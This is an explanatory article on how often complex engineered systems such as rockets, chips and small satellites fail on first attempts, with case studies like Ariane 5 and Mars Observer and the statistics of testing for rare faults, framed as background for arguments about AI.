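# First-Attempt Failure and Recovery in Complex Engineered Systems, and What It Implies for AI

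## What counts as a first attempt, and what counts as failure?

A complex engineered system is a machine or network, such as a rocket, a power grid or an air traffic control service, whose behaviour depends on many interacting parts. Its first attempt is the first time its builders run the complete new system under real operating conditions, usually after testing the parts separately. Some systems fail at that point, some work, and many have mixed results that builders and critics describe differently. Reliability engineers and safety researchers study why first attempts fail and how failed systems recover. Their work also interests people who think about artificial intelligence, some of whom argue that humanity might get only one attempt at a sufficiently capable AI system.

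Counting how often first attempts fail requires deciding which event was the first attempt and what would have counted as failure, and reasonable people disagree about both.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out engineers' standard vocabulary for things going wrong. A system's service is what the system does as its users perceive it. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

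An invented example is a controller for the pump that fills a town's water tank. It is meant to keep the water between one and three metres deep. Every second it reads a depth sensor, stores the reading in centimetres, and starts the pump if the number is below 100 or stops it if the number reaches 300. The programmer gave the stored number one byte of memory, which holds values from 0 to 255, so a reading of 256 wraps round to 0.

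That one-byte field is the fault. It stayed dormant at the factory, where engineers tried the controller on a two-metre tank with a lower stop level and every stored reading was right. In the town's tank, the water rises to 260 cm but the stored number is 4, which is the error. Nobody outside can notice it yet, because the pump ought to be running at 260 cm, and it is. The failure occurs when the water passes three metres and the controller no longer does its job, leaving the pump running because the stored number never reaches 300.

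An error does not always lead to a failure. If the town draws water faster than the pump supplies it and the depth falls back to 250 cm, the next reading replaces the wrong number with a correct one, and the error leaves no trace. A float switch that cuts the pump's power at three metres would also keep the error from causing a failure.

Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The controller's failure is a fault in the waterworks that contains it, and if the waterworks can drain the overflow, its customers may never see a failure. Avižienis and colleagues meant the definitions to fit anything from a logic gate to a computer network with its human operators. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) applies them to the smallest case, an AND gate with one input stuck at 0. The gate should output 1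 only when both inputs are 1, so the fault produces an error only when both inputs ought to be 1. It leads to a failure only if a decision that relies on the gate then comes out wrong.

A controller can also fail while meeting its specification exactly. If the town's contract had called for readings only up to 255 cm, the tank would still have overflowed. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is for, not by its specification, and would place the fault here in the specification. The drawback is that people may recognise a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may then disagree about it. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

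Other communities use the same three words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. A programmer's slip is then an error, and it comes before the fault. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) points out that "error" in the IEEE's software glossary matches "fault" in the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues. According to *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats every failure as a fault but not every fault as a failure. None of these usages is wrong, but a good reason to prefer the 2004 scheme is that it distinguishes between a defect in the design, a wrong state inside the running machine and a loss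 that users suffer. Researchers still apply it to new technology, as *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) does for programs that run on a blockchain.

### Complicated and complex systems

How much a system can surprise its builders depends on its complexity as well as its defects. Safety researchers distinguish complicated systems from complex ones, and a workable test is whether someone could list in advance how the parts will interact. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) uses a jet airliner as an example. As a machine, the airliner is complicated. It has more parts than one person can grasp, but engineers can take it apart, reassemble it and, in principle, describe it completely. In service it becomes complex, because tired crews, uneven training and procedures that drift away from the manual affect it in ways that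 no engineering specification covers.

The number of parts does not determine whether a system is complex. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) locates complexity in the nature of the interactions. Its example of a small complex system is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules about their neighbours. This is an awkward case for the listing test because the rules are easy to list, but nobody can list the patterns they produce over many steps without running the game. The list therefore has to cover what the parts do in combination as well as the contacts between neighbours.

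Researchers disagree about how sharp the line is between complicated and complex systems. Poli's *A Note on the Difference Between Complicated and Complex Social Systems* argues that they differ in type, not degree. *Beyond the limits of knowledge*, by Judge, Elahi and colleagues, also calls them fundamentally different, but adds that the split is not absolute in practice and that a system can move from one side to the other as its circumstances change. The airliner seems to favour the looser view, since the same aircraft sits on both sides of the line. A defender of the strict view could answer that the aircraft is one system and the aircraft with its crews, controllers and rules is another. For anyone counting first attempts, both views imply that a machine engineers have tested exhaustively on its own may still be untried with the people and rules it will operate among.

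The distinction also separates component failures from systemic ones. If a badly made brake seizes and a tyre bursts on landing, McDermid and colleagues would attribute that to a component. They reserve "systemic" for failures that arise from interactions between the parts, or between the system and its surroundings, whether or not a broken part sets them off. When no part is broken, the failure still has a fault behind it in the vocabulary of faults and errors, but the fault is in the design of the whole system or in what the designers assumed about its surroundings.

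### Four things called a first try

People use "first try" for at least four different events.

| Event | Pump controller | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | The depth sensor alone, in a bucket of water | One engine on a test stand |
| First test of the assembled system | Sensor, controller and pump together, on the factory's tank | The complete vehicle, firing its engine while clamps hold it to the pad |
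| First operational use | The first night of filling the town's tank | The first launch with a customer's satellite |
| A try whose failure rules out another | A first fill in a town that could not afford to rebuild after a flood | A launch on which the company has spent the last of its money |

Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into a development phase, which ends with the decision that the system has passed its acceptance tests, and a use phase, in which it delivers service. Component tests and factory trials belong to development, and they are not first attempts in the sense of running a complete system under real conditions. A rocket's maiden flight with a dummy payload falls between the two phases. It delivers nothing to a customer and the builder will probably call it a test, but it is a first attempt because the vehicle is complete and the conditions are real. This matters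 for comparisons between fields, because an industry that has to test in flight will look worse than one that can find its failures in a factory.

A try is critical if its failure would rule out another, whether it is the system's first run or its five-hundredth. The first such try is called the first critical try. Whether a try is critical also depends on who would be trying again. An exploded rocket never flies again, but its builder usually builds another. If the builder goes bankrupt, competitors carry on and may learn from the wreckage. The dispute about AI concerns a failure after which nobody would be able to try again.

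Even when we agree on which event counts as an attempt, the count depends on whether we are counting attempts for the whole system or for one of its parts. For example, a new rocket might have a single main engine of a type that has flown nine times on an older vehicle, and an upper stage that has flown twice on that vehicle. The new rocket's first launch would be the tenth attempt for the engine type and the third for the upper stage.

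The US Code of Federal Regulations requires a launch operator to estimate the probability of failure. The evidence required depends on how many times the "vehicle or vehicle stage" has flown. With fewer than two flights, the estimate must account for all previous flights of vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances. With two or more, it must account for the vehicle's or stage's own record. In the imagined launch, the upper stage has its own record, but the estimate for the vehicle must rely on the flights of those other vehicles.

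When an engine that has flown nine times is put on a new vehicle, its record is good evidence about the engine but much weaker evidence about the launch. The new vehicle may shake the engine differently or feed it fuel at a different pressure, and the joint between the two has never flown. A builder and a critic can accurately describe the same launch as a tenth flight and a first flight, so it is more informative to ask which parts and connections are new.

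### Grades of failure

The outcome of a first attempt often falls between success and total loss. Avižienis and colleagues call it a partial failure when a system loses some of its functions or performance but keeps running in a degraded mode, such as slow service or emergency service only. They also distinguish the failure, which is an event, from the outage that follows and the restoration that ends it. A pump that stops at midnight and runs properly again by morning has failed and recovered. A total loss is a failure after which service is never restored.

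Scales for rating the severity of a failure also disagree. Avižienis and colleagues compare the harm with the benefit of the service. A failure is minor if the two are similar in size and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater. McDermid and colleagues describe a safety engineering scale based on injuries, which runs from a single minor injury to several deaths or serious injuries. If the town's tank overflows into a museum and destroys the collection without hurting anyone, the failure is plausibly catastrophic on the first scale but is not covered by the second.

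Definitions of failure also depend on their purpose. Under the 2012 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a launch vehicle fails, for flight safety analysis, when it "does not complete any phase of normal flight". If an upper stage shuts down early and the satellite climbs the rest of the way on its own fuel, the customer may call the launch a success, but a safety analyst applying the rule would record a failure. The analyst would be right to do so, because the next early shutdown might come at a worse moment.

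The same projects can have different failure rates depending on what counts as failure. In an invented example, ten towns install new pumping stations. Five stations work fully from the first night. One overflows, but a technician corrects it the next morning and it works from then on. Two never get beyond half their planned capacity. Two flood, and their owners scrap them. Counting only total losses gives a failure rate of 20 per cent. Counting every station that never delivered its full service gives 40 per cent. Counting every station that did not work properly the first time adds the repaired one and gives 50 per cent.

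The denominator can change too. Suppose two more towns ordered stations but cancelled them before completion because the money ran out. Avižienis and colleagues call this a development failure. A count of first attempts leaves these stations out because they never reached one. A count of projects includes them as failures, which raises the failure rate from 5 in 10 to 7 in 12, or 58 per cent. A field that abandons its weakest designs early can therefore show a better record on first attempts than a field that builds everything it starts.

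It can also be unclear when a first attempt ends. A rocket flight is over within a fairly definite time, but a pumping station runs for decades. If it first overflows in its eighth month, somebody has to decide whether the overflow belongs to the first attempt or to ordinary service. A longer time window can raise the count of failures but cannot lower it. A failure rate is therefore hard to compare with others without a stated window, grade of failure and unit (engine, vehicle or project).

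### Spares, repairs and shared causes

Three more terms help explain whether a fault leads to a lasting loss. Redundancy is spare capacity or duplicate parts that can take over when a part fails. A recovery channel is a means of reaching and repairing a failed system, such as a radio link, a backup copy or, in a living cell, a repair enzyme. A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason.

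The number of failures counted depends on whether a system recovers with a spare or needs a repair. If a second pump starts automatically when the first one breaks, the town never loses its water, so nothing has failed from the town's point of view. If a technician has to come and restore the water, the service has failed. Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish maintenance from fault tolerance by its need for an outside agent. They call a system "closed" where removing faults is impractical, as with the hardware of a deep space probe.

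Redundancy helps only to the extent that the duplicates fail independently. A second identical pump protects the town against a worn bearing because the bearings in both pumps are unlikely to fail on the same night. But a second identical controller doesn't protect against the error caused by storing the water level in one byte. Both stored readings wrap around to 0 at 256 cm, so they match even though they are wrong, and the tank overflows.

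## How often do new systems fail the first time?

Rockets have a long public record of first flights. Between a tenth and a half of new rockets fail when they first fly, depending mainly on what counts as new, so the claim that complex systems seldom work the first time is too strong for rockets. It fits computer chips better, at least according to one industry survey. First satellites from new builders succeed about half the time.

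### Counting first flights

The lowest failure rate for new rockets, about 1 in 10, comes from two risk analysts, one at NASA and one retired from it. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new American launch vehicles since 1980. The confidence bounds on that average run from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7. Cross and Vesely pooled first and second flights because the two had similar records and pooling gave a larger sample.

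The sample keeps the failure rate low in two ways. It includes only rockets from developers with at least five successful launches behind them. It also includes existing rockets as new vehicles if they had a new engine, a different upper stage or a different set of strap-on boosters, so the Atlas 5 and the Delta 4 each appear as nine new vehicles.

Day (2006), in *Our rockets always blow up*, went through the first orbital attempts of 48 rocket families, from Sputnik's launcher onwards, and found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures. The count is of whole families, so the Atlas 5 and the Delta 4 get one entry each. A little under half of the families failed on their first attempt. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, had just crashed on its debut, and many people were saying that most new rockets do.

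*First flight facts*, a response in the same online magazine, The Space Review, objected that rockets from the dawn of the space age are a poor guide to modern ones because almost nobody then knew how to build a launcher. It counted first flights from January 1980 to March 2002, and included only vehicles that did not derive directly from an existing one. Of 29 such vehicles, 14 (48 per cent) failed on their first flight, so leaving out the early rockets did not lower the failure rate. A satellite that arrived intact in a poor orbit could count as a failure. By the same standard, about 6 per cent of all launches since 1980 had failed, so a new rocket's first flight was about eight times as likely to fail as the average launch.

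In that count, established companies failed on 33 per cent of their first flights with a new vehicle (6 of 18), compared with 73 per cent for novices (8 of 11). The count covers only 29 vehicles, so one or two different outcomes would have changed these percentages noticeably.

Cross and Vesely found a failure rate of only 10 per cent, probably more because of how they define "new" than because their data cover one country and a longer period. They count variants such as a Delta 4 with two extra boosters, which is mostly a rocket that has already flown. Experience does not explain the low rate, since their developers were all experienced too.

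Rockets may also have improved. *Analysis and Data* (2013), by Seradata, a company that sells a database of space launches, lists 22 "brand new" rockets since 1990, of which 11 failed on their maiden flight. Failures fell from 8 of the 12 rockets that first flew in the 1990s to 3 of the 10 that first flew from 2000 onwards, and Seradata suggests that new rockets are becoming more reliable. The evidence for this is weak, because even if the risk had not changed, three or fewer of the 11 failures would fall in the later group about one time in ten by chance. The list also includes variants, such as the Ariane 5GS, that are not strictly brand new.

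The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which predicts launch reliability for US national security missions, reports that seven of 11 small rockets succeeded on their first flight. Small rockets have a worse record than medium ones.

| Count | What counted as new | Period | Failures on first flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross and Vesely | New or substantially modified US vehicles, experienced developers only | 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 (10%), first and second flights together |
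| The Aerospace Corporation | Families of small launch vehicles | To 2019 | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Day | Families of launch vehicles | Sputnik to early 2006 | 21 of 48 (44%), plus 2 partial |
| The Space Review | Vehicles not directly derived from another | 1980–March 2002 | 14 of 29 (48%) |
| Seradata | "Brand new" rockets, including some variants | 1990–2013 | 11 of 22 (50%) |

The overall launch record has since become an even worse guide to first flights, because established rockets now fly so often. Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025) counts 8 failures in 259 orbital attempts in 2024, or 3 per cent, excluding four suborbital launches of SpaceX's Starship. Two of the eight failures were maiden flights. Japan's KAIROS blew up after five seconds because its safety system was set too cautiously and destroyed the rocket over a minor deviation. It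 failed again on its second flight in December. Europe's Ariane 62 put 9 of its 11 payloads into the right orbits before a fault in an auxiliary unit stopped its main upper-stage engine from firing a third time. Slingshot Aerospace does not list the debuts that succeeded, so its figures cannot be used to calculate a first-flight failure rate for 2024.

### Estimating the risk before a first flight

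Engineers often estimate a rocket's risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists the ways components can fail and combines their probabilities. Cross and Vesely report that new rockets have failed significantly more often than these models predicted. They say this is because the models typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many of its faults. The models leave out or underestimate design errors, poor quality control and bad installation. They also miss linked failures caused by system-level mistakes, which go undetected because builders do little testing of the entire vehicle.

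Their own method applies historical failure rates to an imagined two-stage rocket, with three liquid-fuelled engines and two solid boosters on the first stage and two liquid-fuelled engines on the upper stage. For each kind of part, they divide the number of failures on early flights by the number flown. Upper-stage engines, for example, failed 3 times in 148, so two of them add about 4 percentage points to the risk. Combining all the parts gives a probability of 0.134, or about 1 in 7.5, that the first flight fails. This is higher than the historical 1 in 10 because the imagined rocket has more engines than the average one.

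The estimate then falls to 0.070 after one flight, 0.024 after five and 0.013 after ten. These figures apply only if every flight succeeds. They describe how much more confident an analyst should become with each success, not how fast rockets improve. All eleven published values, for zero to ten flights, match the formula 0.134 × 1.1 / (1.1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of successful flights. This formula has the form of a standard Bayesian update in which the starting estimate carries about as much weight as one flight. If one of the ten flights had failed, and the builders had learnt nothing from it, the same update would give about 0.10, compared with 0.134 before the first flight.

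Cross and Vesely also use the curve to credit good preparation. If the boosters, the upper-stage engines and their steering are established designs, an analyst can treat those parts as if they had already flown five times, which lowers the first-flight failure estimate from 0.134 to about 0.09. A programme that found and fixed every hidden defect on the ground would get credit for ten flights and start with a failure probability of 1 in 75. Analysts must judge how much credit to give, though, and Cross and Vesely caution that new technology can fail in ways nobody has seen before.

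### Reliability growth

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and fix faults during use. It is a change in the system itself, not in an analyst's confidence about it. The Aerospace Corporation, drawing on more than 800 US and European launches, calls it one of the most significant factors in launch reliability.

The engineer J. T. Duane proposed the best-known model of it in 1964. If *N* is the total number of failures a system has had after *t* hours of running, Duane's model is

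*N* = *K* × *t*^(1 − α)

where *K* reflects how bad the system was to begin with and α measures how quickly it improves. If α is 0, failures keep arriving at the same rate for ever. The larger α is, the more slowly they accumulate.

Suppose a new machine has a *K* of 1 and an α of 0.5, so that its total number of failures is the square root of its running time in hours. It fails 10 times in its first 100 hours and has failed 100 times by 10,000 hours. Its failure rate after *t* hours is the slope of the curve, 0.5 divided by the square root of *t*. At 100 hours the machine is failing about once every 20 hours, and at 10,000 hours about once every 200. To halve the failure rate, its owners must run it for four times as long and keep fixing what breaks.

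Seradata's figures for new rockets follow a similar curve if we count flights instead of hours. The failure rate was 50 per cent on first flights, 30 per cent on second flights, and 13, 15 and 8 per cent on the next three. Adding these up gives an average of 0.5 failures per rocket after one flight and 1.17 after five, which corresponds to an α of about 0.47.

The model applies when people can run a system, watch it fail, repair it and run it again. It cannot predict how the first run will go, because *K* and α are estimated from failures that have already happened. The curve is a fitted pattern, not a law of nature, so the predicted improvement will stop if the team stops looking for faults.

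### Chips in first silicon

Engineers can't test a new chip itself until the factory sends back the first finished chips, which they call first silicon. If these have a flaw that requires a design change, the company has to pay for another round of manufacturing, called a respin.

The usual source for how often new chips work the first time they are made is a survey by Siemens EDA and the Wilson Research Group. Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, quotes a Siemens executive who put the rate at 32 per cent in 2020, 24 per cent in 2022 and 14 per cent in 2024. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) gives 5 per cent. Siemens EDA sells software for checking designs before manufacture, so it benefits when customers think checking has become harder, and the executive's remarks accompanied news of AI tools for doing it.

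The steepness of the decline is uncertain for other reasons too. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, the survey recruited people from industry lists until 2022 and from a commercial sample provider from 2024, so results from before and after the switch are not directly comparable. The fall from 14 to 5 per cent is more reliable because both surveys recruited in the same way. But Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had only 320 participants who worked on this kind of chip, so 5 per cent is just 16 people. Many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which may be harder to get right than the average chip.

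Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes first-silicon success as fairly stable for most of the past 20 years before this drop, and warns against blaming any single cause. The recent figures may exaggerate the decline, but a success rate of 32 per cent would mean most chips need at least one more attempt.

This does not mean that chip designers are worse engineers than rocket builders, because first silicon goes to a laboratory rather than a customer. It is more like a factory test of the assembled system than a first flight. A flaw found then causes delays and costs money, but the company can fix it before anyone depends on the chip.

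### First satellites

CubeSats are small satellites made of one or more cube-shaped units, each about ten centimetres on a side, that fit a standard launch container. They are useful for studying first attempts because hundreds of organisations have built at least one. Much of what we know about their success comes from Michael Swartwout, an engineer at Saint Louis University who has also built them with students.

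Swartwout (2013), in *The First One Hundred CubeSats*, found that 9 of the first 13 CubeSat missions failed and that only 8 of the first 36 survived launch and worked. He counted a mission as a failure if its operator said so or if he could find no evidence that it had met its goals. He also assumed that a satellite had failed if it worked for fewer than 60 days, unless he found evidence otherwise. The outcomes were not independent, because a single rocket failure in 2006 destroyed 14 satellites.

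First missions were succeeding more often by about 2014. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Half of All First-Time CubeSat Projects End in Failure*, Swartwout found that a builder's first spacecraft had a 50 per cent chance of success. Schools that went on to build a second or third spacecraft succeeded 75 to 80 per cent of the time.

A larger count suggests that the type of builder matters as well as the number of attempts. *Reliving 24 Years in the Next 12 Minutes* (Swartwout, 2018) covers 344 university satellites from 1994 to 2017, about 40 per cent of which achieved none of their main objectives. Excluding launch failures, the failure rate was 25 per cent at universities that their governments had designated as national centres for spacecraft engineering, and 65 per cent at independent schools with fewer than four missions. The 65 per cent figure includes some later missions, but first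 missions must make up a large share of it, since 95 of the 168 schools had built only one satellite. Swartwout attributes many of the student failures to a lack of time for testing the whole satellite.

### Who drops out of the count

People remember first attempts failing more often than they did, because a rocket that explodes makes a better story than one that works. Day's list of first-time successes includes the Saturn 5, which took the Apollo crews to the Moon. The first nuclear test, Trinity, also worked.

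Figures for later attempts have a different problem. They include only the builders who tried again, so the average improves when the weakest builders leave, even if the others get no better. The Space Review found that novice companies' failure rate fell to 33 per cent by the third launch, but attributed this as much to companies that did not survive their second launch as to learning.

Seradata's list contains a hint of the same effect. Of the 11 rockets that failed on their maiden flight, 10 flew again, and 5 of those failed a second time. Of the 11 that succeeded, 10 flew again, and 1 of those failed on its second flight. These 20 rockets are too few to settle the matter, but their results fit the idea that some rockets and teams are better from the start. They fit less well with the idea that an early failure leads teams to find and fix the faults.

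Many CubeSat builders stop after one satellite. Swartwout (2021), in *Small Satellite Reliability*, reports that 194 of the 330 organisations that had launched a CubeSat had built only one, and 79 of those had flown nothing in the past four years. Organisations with four or more missions are much more reliable, and he asks whether this is "cause or effect". Practice may make them reliable, or reliable builders may be more likely to get funding for a fourth satellite. Newcomers also lower the field's average reliability. Swartwout (2017), in *CubeSats and Mission Success*, expects failure rates to stay high for as long as new programmes keep building new CubeSats.

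Some projects are never counted. Cross and Vesely require five successful launches, which excludes every company that gave up before reaching five. Swartwout starts tracking a university satellite only once someone has published a launch date for it, so his failure rate omits teams that run out of money before then.

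## Why does a design that passes its tests fail in use?

A rocket can fail on its first flight even if every part passed its tests and the test results were accurate. Small risks add up when a machine needs thousands of parts, and parts that work well alone can interfere with one another. Flight conditions also differ from test conditions, and some faults are so rare that no affordable test would reveal them. Whether the builders started from a simpler system that already worked may also matter.

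### Many parts, each slightly unreliable

Suppose a machine needs all of its 1,000 parts, and each part works on 99.9 per cent of runs. If the parts fail independently, the chance that they all work on the same run is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

The machine fails on nearly two runs in three, even though an engineer who tested any one part 100 times would probably see no failures. For the machine to work on 99 per cent of runs, each part could fail only about once in 100,000 runs.

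The answer depends heavily on the assumption that parts fail independently. If all 1,000 parts failed only together, from a single shared cause, the machine would work on 99.9 per cent of runs. If no two parts ever failed on the same run, every run would have one failed part and the machine would never work.

Failures with a shared cause are less harmful than independent failures to a machine that needs every part, but more harmful to one that relies on spares. A machine that needs all of its 1,000 parts, each of which fails independently once in a thousand runs, works 37 per cent of the time. If every part has a duplicate that fails independently, each pair fails once in a million runs, and the machine works 99.9 per cent of the time. If whatever breaks a part always breaks its duplicate too, the machine still works only 37 per cent of the time.

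Multiplying the reliability of parts also leaves out failures that happen while every part works. Cross and Vesely found that new rockets fail more often than models built from component failures predict, and this omission is one reason.

### Parts that disturb one another

A machine with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so 1,000 parts make 499,500 pairs. A problem may also arise only when three parts interact, or twenty. The number of groups of all sizes is 2^*n*, which for 1,000 parts has 302 digits.

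Even 30 parts form 435 pairs and more than a billion groups. If the parts are rocket engines that can each be running or shut down, testing every combination for one second would take 34 years. Those tests would still leave out differences in thrust and the order of the shutdowns.

These counts exaggerate the problem, because most parts of a sensible design hardly affect each other. Testers can also try many interactions at once. A single firing of all 30 engines tests all 435 pairs, although in only one of the billion combinations. It can reveal problems that no number of single-engine tests would.

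The Soviet Union never test-fired the complete first stage of the N1, the rocket it built to land people on the Moon. The stage had 30 engines, and all four N1 launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed. Spinellis's *What can software developers learn from the Soviet Moon Landing Program?*, which draws on Wikipedia, reports that some of the engine valves were operated by explosive charges and could not reopen once shut. Engineers therefore tested engines only one at a time, and apparently only two from each batch of six. They also had to send the stages to the launch site in pieces by rail, which made testing harder.

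At least two of the four failures came from interactions that a test of one engine could not have shown. On the third launch, unexpected eddies under the first stage set the rocket rolling faster than its controls could correct. On the fourth, the six central engines shut down as planned, but the sudden stop sent a shock wave through the propellant lines and burst them. The second launch, by contrast, failed when an oxygen pump exploded in one engine, which more thorough testing of single engines might have prevented.

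Firing the whole stage on the ground would probably have revealed the shock wave, but might not have revealed the roll, since air flows differently around a rocket that is clamped down.

### Conditions that the tests left out

Europe's Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first launch, in June 1996, because of software that had worked on the Ariane 4. The software ran in the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), one routine aligned the sensors before lift-off and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Keeping it running had let Ariane 4 engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. The Ariane 5 did not need the routine, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

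One number in the routine grew with the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted this number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number stayed safely below that limit on the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, which pushed the number over the limit.

This was much like the fault in the pump controller, whose one-byte field was too small for the water level. Unlike the controller, the Ariane software detected the problem and, as it was programmed to do for any such problem, reported a failure and shut down its processor. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down less than a tenth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read the diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

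Shutting down a unit makes sense if its hardware has broken at random and a healthy backup is ready. The board traced the instruction to shut down to a culture in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this type of error, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three could not go out of range or had a large safety margin.

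The project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial reference unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. Engineers simulated complete flights, but with software models in place of the real units. They had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they considered them already qualified. The inquiry board accepted their reasons as technically valid, but concluded that feeding the unit simulated signals for the new trajectory would have exposed the fault on the ground.

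The loss of Mars Observer probably had a similar explanation, though the evidence is weaker. NASA lost contact in August 1993, three days before the spacecraft was due to enter Mars orbit. Controllers had programmed it to go silent for 14 minutes while it pressurised its propellant tanks, to protect the transmitter from the shock of explosive valves, and they never heard from it again. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) had neither wreckage nor data from the failure, so it considered about 60 possible causes and ruled out those that could not have silenced the spacecraft during those 14 minutes and kept it silent.

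The board thought an oxidiser leak was the most probable cause. During the eleven-month journey, oxidiser could have seeped through the one-way valves meant to hold it back and condensed in cold tubing. Pressurising the tanks would then have pushed it into a line containing fuel, and the two ignite on contact. The tubing would have burst and sent the spacecraft into a spin.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission for NASA, tested identical valves after the loss. The results suggested that one or two grams could have leaked through normally working valves in eleven months. The board calculated that even a few tenths of a gram would be a serious concern. But when Air Force researchers mixed the two chemicals in similar tubing, most tests produced no pressure surge. The board described its explanation as "supported (but not proven)" and kept three others open, including a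 short circuit and a failed pressure regulator.

The American Institute of Physics reported that the original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. Managers postponed this until the spacecraft approached Mars, because early pressurisation had caused problems on other spacecraft. If the board was right about the leak, the delay avoided a known danger but created a new one. An anonymous engineer told the Los Angeles Times (1994), "The valves were never intended to be operated that way."

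*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, argues that tests on Earth could not have faithfully reproduced the conditions of Mars Observer's flight. This is partly right, since the Air Force tests could not reproduce weightlessness. But JPL's valve tests suggest that engineers could have found the leak before launch if they had thought to look for it. The essay also says the explosion happened when the engine was restarted, whereas the board thought the damage happened earlier, during pressurisation.

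Surprises like these probably cause a minority of launch failures. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) found launch vehicle errors on 52 of 795 US orbital flights from 1980 to 2015. It attributed about a third of the 52 to design, which includes unexpected flight conditions, and about half to processes such as manufacturing and assembly. It also classed software errors as process errors, so the design category might miss a failure like the Ariane 5's.

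### Faults too rare to find

Testing in realistic conditions can still miss a fault that appears rarely enough. Suppose each trial of a system fails with the same unknown probability *p*, and the trials do not affect one another. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure probability that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5 per cent:

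(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 1 per cent, because a system that failed more often than that would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. This does not imply a 95 per cent chance that the true failure probability is below 1 per cent. That chance also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.

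For ten successful trials, the exact upper bound on the risk of failure is 26 per cent. Cross and Vesely estimated only 1.3 per cent for their imagined rocket after ten successful flights. Their figure is lower because it is a best guess that also uses the records of other rockets, while the bound is the highest risk that is plausible given the ten flights alone.

For a system that runs continuously, the upper bound on the failure rate after *T* hours without a failure is about 3/*T* per hour. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would therefore take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years.

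In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli looked for a way around this problem and found none that would work for software such as flight controls. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours on average. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years to see one failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

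Butler and Finelli then asked whether reliability growth, the fall in failure rate as researchers remove bugs, could shorten the wait. They took six programs from an earlier experiment and extended each one's trend until it reached the target. Finding the last bug they needed to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version is wrong once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will be wrong on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But people who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. Proving that the versions almost never fail together would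 take about as much testing as proving that one version almost never fails.

A program might meet the target even if no one can demonstrate it by testing. This limit on testing is less severe for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use, but testers can try ten a second, Butler and Finelli's expected testing time falls to 1.3 years.

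Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up a claim of an extremely low rate of dangerous failures if nobody can demonstrate it.

Faults that are individually rare can together cause many failures. Suppose a program has one fault that causes a failure every 100 hours on average, and 1,000 others that each cause one every million hours. A 1,000-hour test would trigger the common fault about ten times but reveal only about one of the rare ones. After the programmers had fixed everything they found, the program would still fail about once every 1,000 hours, nearly always because of a fault they had never seen.

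In a 1984 paper in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, Edward Adams modelled software problems as random events, with each defect causing them at its own rate. Most of the benefit of fixing defects in advance came from a small number that caused problems often and were found early. Fixes could also introduce new errors. He concluded that, for most defects discovered after the code had seen hundreds of months of use, a typical user would do better to wait until a defect caused a problem before fixing it.

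### Building without working stages

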